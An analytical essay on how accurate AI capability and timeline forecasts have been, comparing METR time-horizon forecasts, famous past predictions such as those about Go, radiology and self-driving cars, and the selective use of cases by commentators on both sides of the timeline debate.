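Most forecasts for 2026 resolve at the end of December, so any count made before then is incomplete. A few are already informative. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's work, at which the model's success rate falls to a given level. The record time horizon across models can only go up.

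Between 20 April and 11 May, the LEAP panel forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success that any AI model would reach by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 hours among superforecasters and 3 hours among the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that METR announced a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos on 8 May, before the survey closed. The public's median forecast was already too low, and the other two would also be too low if the record rose by more than another 0.4 hours.

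The experts' forecast was reasonable when they made it. A rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months is a doubling about every seven months, close to the average rate from 2019 to 2025. In effect, they extended the long-run trend, a method that was very hard to beat in the 2022 tournament, just as progress was speeding up.

In January, Cotra forecast that the time horizon at 50% success would rise from just under five hours to 24 hours by the end of 2026. She explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she had raised her estimate because recent progress might be faster. By early March, she thought 24 hours was clearly too low.

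She also forecast whether AI would be able to do ten specific tasks by the end of the year. She gave five of them about an 80% chance and five harder ones about 20%, so she expected about five successes. She checked the forecasts on 13 August in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). AI had finished a *Pokémon* game and solved the hardest problem at that summer's Mathematical Olympiad. She thought it could probably also make a simple visual novel, and that it had met her standard for publishable mathematics "in spirit", though perhaps not the requirement to write the paper. Organising a 100-guest wedding was still far out of reach.

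Her impression was that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. The count only weakly supports this. If five successes were spread evenly from mid-January to the end of December, about three would have come by mid-August. She had two clear successes and two debatable ones. Mathematics was well ahead of her forecast, but logistics and video were roughly on track.

### Bias depends on the forecaster, the period and the question

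The scored sets don't support one correction that could be applied to every AI forecast.

| Forecasters | Scored in | Too slow about | Too fast about |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016 | 2023 | Text and coding | Games and robotics |
| AI researchers, 2022 | 2023 | Language tasks | Too early to tell |
| Metaculus users, from 2019 | 2023 | Benchmarks | Computing power, numbers of papers |
| Superforecasters and experts, 2022 | 2025 | Benchmarks and the Olympiad | Climate technology |
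| AI Digest respondents, 2024–25 | 2026 | Revenue, hacking, computer use | Public concern, fixing software |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | 2026 | OpenAI's revenue, slightly | Most other measures |

The direction of the error depended mostly on the type of question. In 2022, AI researchers, superforecasters and other experts usually underestimated how fast language models' test scores would rise. The errors about physical tasks and public concern went the other way. Revenue forecasts missed in both directions. Market forecasts for expert systems in the 1980s were far too high, and the AI Digest forecast for 2025 was far too low.

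Forecasting errors have changed over time as forecasters adjusted their expectations. The large underestimates came from forecasts made in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT. By the end of 2024, people who followed AI closely had raised their expectations enough that their benchmark forecasts for the next year were about right. *AI 2027* overestimated the pace of progress. In early 2026, coding forecasts were again too slow. Correcting each year's forecasts for the previous year's error would have required changing the direction of the correction at least once.

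Differences between groups also change over time. In 2022, superforecasters predicted slower progress on AI benchmarks than experts did. In the spring of 2026, the median superforecaster on the LEAP panel expected AI to reach an 80% success rate on eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did.

None of these sets contains a resolved forecast of human-level AI, and short-term accuracy has so far been a poor guide to who is right about it. In the 2022 tournament, the most and least accurate forecasters did not differ systematically in their views about long-term risks. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about as well as people who expected it later, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026). People can agree on next year's benchmark scores but disagree by decades about when human-level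 AI will arrive, because they interpret high scores differently.

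## How each side of the timeline debate chooses its cases

People who argue about when human-level AI will arrive keep returning to the same few past forecasts. The table compares the eight best-known cases.

| Case | Forecast people remember | Source | Direction | Capability or deployment | Contrary forecasts at the time | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early AI | Machines can do any human work within 20 years | Simon, 1960 | Too fast | Capability | Pierce, Shannon, Dreyfus | Not achieved |
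| Machine translation | Working systems in three to five years | Dostert, 1954 | Too fast | Mostly deployment | Bar-Hillel, who was later too slow | Beats human translators in tests on several language pairs |
| Expert systems | An $8 billion AI market in ten years | International Resource Development, 1983 | Too fast | Deployment | Schank, Winston | Survives inside other software |
| Go | A win at least ten years away | A remark by Coulom, 2014 | Too slow | Capability | Hsu, Yamashita, Bowling | Programs far stronger than people |
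| Protein structure | A solution decades away | Ramakrishnan, looking back in 2020 | Too slow | Capability | Hardly any dated forecasts | Solved for most single proteins |
| Self-driving cars | Everywhere by about 2020 | Brin, Urmson, Musk | Too fast | Deployment | Most car makers, Brooks | Driverless taxis in at least 15 cities |
| Radiology | AI better within five years, so stop training | Hinton, 2016 | Too fast | Both | Dreyer | Record numbers of training posts |
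| Mathematics | Olympiad gold by 2025 very unlikely | Christiano, superforecasters | Too slow | Capability | Yudkowsky, Manifold traders | Olympiad gold in 2025; Riemann hypothesis proved with AI in November 2026 |

In almost every case, someone disagreed with the famous forecast when it was made. Protein structure is the exception, because hardly anyone predicted a date. Mathematics is the only case where several groups wrote down probabilities beforehand.

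Each of the three forecasts that were too slow concerned a single task with a clear test of success. The five that were too fast concerned general intelligence, or products and services that people had to buy, license or trust. The kind of case someone compares with human-level AI therefore largely determines their conclusion about how soon it will arrive. The five-to-three split is weak evidence about forecasters in general, because these cases were included for being famous.

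### Forecasters who were right

In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews attended a conference of effective altruists, a movement that tries to find the best ways to do good. He wrote an article saying he was dismayed by how much they talked about AI risk. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), he says he was obviously wrong. Several people he met there bet their careers on AI, including Chris Olah, who went on to co-found Anthropic. Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, who came out of the same movement, made forecasts for 2025 that he calls "very, very accurate". Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and spending was on track for $650–700 billion.

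Matthews admits he doesn't remember everyone he talked to in 2015. Those he remembers later became prominent, and he would be less likely to recall someone who had bet a career on an idea about AI that failed. A career choice also has no date or probability, so nobody can score it as a forecast. Matthews leaves out the revenue forecast that was Aschenbrenner's clearest miss, according to one evaluation. He also leaves out *AI 2027*, which predicted faster progress than occurred in its first year. He does concede the poor record of the Extropians, a group of futurists whose 1990s mailing list included several people who later became leading writers on AI risk.

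He doesn't adopt anyone's timeline and still doubts that the economy will grow by 30% a year. He now works for the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has close ties to the movement, so he is not a neutral judge of its record.

Scott Alexander draws a bolder conclusion from games in *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He gives a 50% chance that AI will take less than four years to go from being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to being smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. He cites chess and Go as precedents for a quick jump from expert to superhuman play.

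Go fits the case for fast progress, since programs went from strong amateur level in 2012 to beating Lee Sedol in 2016. Chess fits less well. A program was good enough to challenge David Levy in 1978, but none beat the world champion in a match until 1997. Radiology fits even less well. A program could spot pneumonia better than a panel of radiologists in 2017, yet radiologists outscored the best AI models on difficult scans in 2026.

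### Yudkowsky's charge against Open Philanthropy

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2025) makes the opposite complaint about the people Matthews praises. He accuses Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, of basing its grants on timelines that were much too long. His main example is a 2020 report by Cotra, who worked there and whom Matthews cites to argue the opposite. The report estimated how much computing power transformative AI would need by comparing it with biological processes such as the workings of the brain, and its median forecast put transformative AI about thirty years away.

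Yudkowsky counted only opinions from before ChatGPT, because he thinks short timelines became respectable afterwards. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, replied with records from 2017. He had asked colleagues at the university's Future of Humanity Institute to draw their probabilities for AGI over time, without seeing one another's answers. The eight median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, so the group's median was 2034. Ord thinks these forecasts have held up well.

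His figures are good evidence against the claim that Oxford's effective altruists all had long timelines. But Yudkowsky's charge was about whose views controlled the grants, which the figures don't show. Another commenter recalled in 2025 that close advisers to Open Philanthropy had expected AGI in ten to twenty years, but this recollection is weaker evidence than a record from 2017.

Others objected that nobody can yet call the long timelines wrong, since the event hasn't happened. One commenter pointed out that Cotra had forecast something more demanding than human-level test scores. Her definition required AI that could speed up the world economy's growth about tenfold, to 20–30% a year. The commenter still expected such AI around 2045.

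Yudkowsky gives no credit for a stated 10% chance of AGI by 2036. He compares the person who offers it to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship who gives it a 10% chance of sinking within a week. The comparison works only if everyone can see that the ship is sinking, but the two sides disagree about whether it is.

He also leaves out cases that would complicate his charge. Cotra, Open Philanthropy's researcher, was much less conservative about training costs than the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. In her report, she expected someone to spend $1 billion on training a single model by 2025, while they expected the most expensive training run of 2024 to cost only $35 million.

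The comparison should also include Yudkowsky's own forecasts. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that he has made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at each stage of his career. In 2017 he bet the economist Bryan Caplan at even odds that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030, and the bet is still open.

### AI as a normal technology

The most influential argument for slow change is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They accept that AI's capabilities may improve quickly, but expect its economic effects to take decades, because companies first have to turn a capability into a product, and then people and organisations have to change how they work.

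Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical case is electricity. For nearly forty years after Edison's first power station, electric motors brought little improvement in productivity. Factory owners gained much from them only after redesigning whole buildings around production lines and retraining their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor also contrast AlphaZero, a game program that taught itself in a few hours, with self-driving cars, which needed over two decades of driving and improvement because any road test could hurt someone.

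Those who expect slow adoption also cite cases that don't favour their argument. They acknowledge that language models have made it fairly trivial to build a translation program, and that translators and copywriters have lost many jobs. They also rely on recent data. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

AlphaFold is an obvious case to add. Millions of researchers started using its predicted protein structures without having to rebuild their laboratories first, which is evidence that individual specialists can adopt AI tools quickly. But medicines that depend on those structures still have to go through years of trials.

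Narayanan and Kapoor expanded on their argument in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), writing that a breakthrough announced tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, since they had never predicted that capabilities would stall. On that reasoning, the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 does not count against their view, but a rapid change in how ordinary organisations work would. They acknowledged that their whole thesis could be wrong, and said this was more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

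They also praise Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. In 2021 he published a year-by-year account of AI's development up to 2026, and they call its technical predictions "eerily accurate". His predictions about social effects mostly went in the wrong direction, as he conceded. This record fits their distinction between capabilities and effects well, but it is only one person's, and they cite it because it was striking.

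*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critic's reply to *AI as Normal Technology*, accepts its points about unreliable systems, misleading benchmarks and slow adoption, but objects that the original paper uses them to understate AI's likely impact. Both sides accept that self-driving cars were delayed, and they mostly disagree about what follows from that.

### Broken promises

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, tells business leaders in *9 reasons AI isn't going to take your job (yet)* (2026) that experts have often been "wildly wrong". His examples are Hinton's forecast about radiologists and what he describes as a 2012 promise by Sergey Brin that driverless cars would be ubiquitous by 2017. Brin had spoken about when ordinary people would be able to experience the cars, which is a much smaller claim. Both forecasters expected too much, but experts have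 also underestimated progress on Go, protein structure and the Olympiad.

In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, Marcus used self-driving cars against that scenario too, noting that they operated in only about 10 of the world's 20,000 cities. The comparison understates the service's size because it gives a small town the same weight as San Francisco. He also cited Google Duplex, a 2018 system that made phone calls for users. It never lived up to its publicity, as he and his colleague Ernest Davis had predicted.

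Marcus publishes predictions and grades them himself. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. Most of those he mentions there were predictions that something would not happen within the year, such as AGI or a fix for language models' tendency to make things up.

Predicting no change tends to produce a good record until the change comes. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (Sempere, 2023) gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. Suppose one forecaster correctly says 2% every year and another says 0%. After 49 quiet years, the second has a perfect record and the first has built up a small penalty. If the catastrophe happens in year 50, the first forecaster moves ahead only then, and narrowly, with a total Brier score of 0.98 against 1.00 (lower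 is better).

Some of Marcus's claims are also hard to mark wrong. He predicted that people would remember 2025 as the peak of an AI bubble, but added that valuations might rise before they fell. A year earlier, in *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, he had called all seven of his core predictions for 2024 right, with "a possible asterisk" for OpenAI's newly announced o3, despite that model's large jump on FrontierMath.

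### Impressive or useful?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) partly agrees with both sides. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he says that models become "more impressive at the rate the short timelines people predict" and "more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict". He expects AGI in the next decade or two.

Patel disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about why AI has had a limited effect on the economy. He calls slow adoption an excuse, and borrows an argument from the AI researcher Steven Byrnes that skilled immigrants start contributing to a new country's economy immediately, so an AI with the same abilities should too. He thinks companies' use of AI is limited because it can't yet learn on the job. The two sides explain the same limited use in incompatible ways, and a single technical advance could end the delay only if Patel is right.

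He also quotes Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who compares current training methods with expert systems. AI companies pay doctors, academics and other specialists billions of dollars to write questions and worked answers. Millidge sees this as a repeat of the 1980s, with examples in place of rules, and moved slightly towards longer timelines because of it. The parallel is good, since the cost of expert labour in each new subject was one reason the expert systems business failed. But relational databases, from the same period, became a lasting industry. Mathematics is another case to add, because training on answers that a computer can check has helped models reach new results there.

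Critics often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts. Patel thinks moving them is sometimes reasonable. If someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work. It can't, so he concludes that his old definition of AGI was too narrow. Optimists can fairly reply that if the definition changes after every success, no one can ever score their forecasts as right.

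He measures usefulness by revenue, and says AI companies earn four orders of magnitude less than AGI would, judging by the tens of trillions of dollars that knowledge workers earn. The gap was closer to three orders of magnitude, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had a combined annualised revenue of about $30 billion at the end of 2025.

That revenue is also the best evidence against his remark. Epoch AI thought the AI Digest survey largely supported Patel, but it also thought the revenue suggested AI was becoming useful faster than people with either short or long timelines had predicted. Cotra had forecast about $17 billion, and the actual figure was $30.5 billion. Even if she had started from the correct figure, the growth she expected would have given only about $24 billion.

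Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she felt she had made the more usual errors in earlier years, overestimating usefulness and underestimating benchmarks, but had not recorded clear predictions. For December 2026 she forecast annualised revenue of $110 billion. (She called this roughly a fivefold rise, but it is only 3.6 times the 2025 figure.)

Revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness, because a company can pay for AI long before getting much work out of it. Patel's remark is more accurate if "useful" means doing whole jobs than if it means being a product that customers want.

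### Reference class tennis

A sceptic says that human-level AI is like self-driving cars, so it will arrive late. An optimist answers that it is like Go, so it will arrive early. The sceptic then cites the promises of the 1960s, and the optimist cites protein structure prediction. People who write about forecasting call this *reference class tennis*. The two sides turn to history because they can't agree whose reasoning to trust, but they then disagree about which cases to use.

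Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the debate is mainly about how technology changes over time. They call the two camps transformationalists and skeptics. Each camp has a way of explaining cases that seem to support the other. The futurist Ray Kurzweil argues that each technology levels off and a steeper one then takes over, so he can treat the failure of expert systems as one flat stretch on a rising curve. Narayanan and Kapoor compare solved benchmarks to false summits, which look like the top of a mountain until the climber reaches them, so they can treat each success as showing that the real goal is further away.

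Fisher and Severini also describe a forecast neither side usually mentions, which overestimated the speed of progress. In the early 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from growth in coal production and concluded that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo (2021) recommended that people drop the terms "outside view" and "inside view" and say which method they meant. He noticed that people used "outside view" for at least eight different things, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for bias and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. Cotra's timelines model appeared on both his list of things people called the outside view and his list of things they called the inside view.

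Kokotajlo worried mainly that weaker methods gain credibility from the good reputation of reference classes. Someone who says "the outside view is that AGI is far off" may have a dataset, or may just find the idea strange. At Yudkowsky's suggestion, Kokotajlo added that many supposed reference classes are only analogies, since a proper class needs a larger sample and a closer resemblance.

One reviewer of the post thought a permanent ban went too far, since people also misuse "truth" and "capitalism". The reviewer preferred asking speakers what they mean. Another reader kept both terms because they distinguish arguments based on patterns from arguments about mechanisms. Kokotajlo called the milder advice "very sensible" but stood by his proposal.

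Defenders of reference classes can also point out that past frequencies help forecasters in ordinary tournaments, even though those forecasters have many classes to choose from. But tournament forecasters often have decades of data on the quantity they are predicting, and they soon learn whether they chose badly. Self-driving cars and Go are analogies for human-level AI by Kokotajlo's standard, and nobody knows yet which is the better analogy.

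### How the cases change in the retelling

Choosing a case is only the first way to influence the result. People also change the forecast, or what counts as the outcome:

- They misquote the forecaster, as when they cite the 1970 promise of human-level AI that Minsky denied making.
- They drop the hedge, as Google did when Coulom's "maybe ten years" for Go became a claim that experts expected at least ten.
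- They stop the story early, as in accounts of machine translation that end with the funding cuts of the 1960s.
- They count one case many times, as when they list the promises of Brin, Urmson and Musk about self-driving cars as separate failures of AI forecasting.
- They swap capability for deployment, as when a young doctor wrote in The New Republic that Hinton had predicted his job "would be obsolete by now".

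Hinton's forecast was only about reading scans, but his advice to stop training radiologists encouraged the doctor's interpretation. Gans and his colleagues studied what radiologists do and concluded that the advice did not obviously follow from the forecast.

Boys Who Cried AI combines several of these errors. The archive collects forecasts that were too fast, so it leaves out the Go experts who expected progress to be slower than it was. It marks Hinton's forecast about reading scans as wrong because the number of American radiologists has grown. It also files Urmson's hope that his son would not need a driving licence under "AGI", although driving is only one task.

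### Two arguments with the missing cases added

Marcus cites two forecasts that were too fast, one by Hinton and one by Brin, to argue that business leaders shouldn't rush to replace their staff with AI. Such examples are easy to find whether or not experts usually expect too much. In Go, protein structure and mathematics, progress came much sooner than experts expected, which weakens his general point. A leader who learns that experts were badly wrong in both directions should consider a wider range of dates, including earlier ones.

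For an argument about jobs, though, the most important missing case is translation. More than a third of the translators who answered the 2024 Society of Authors survey said they had lost work to generative AI. Their clients could accept a cheaper translation without waiting for a regulator or an insurer. Marcus's warning still applies to work where mistakes are dangerous or a licensed professional has to approve the result, but it is much less reassuring for people whose customers can switch to AI on their own.

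Matthews cites accurate forecasters to argue that people should take their community's stranger predictions seriously. In the survey where Cotra came third, Wildeford came 14th out of 421. But the typical respondent, who came from much the same community, greatly underestimated revenue and greatly overestimated public concern. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than the others. The record should also include Cotra's 2020 report, which put transformative AI around 2050.

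Even with these additions, Matthews has good reason to consult this community about the next year or two and to hear out its more surprising claims. But the community has never agreed on a date for human-level AI, so he has no reason to adopt one from it. The eight medians Ord collected at a single Oxford institute spanned 55 years.
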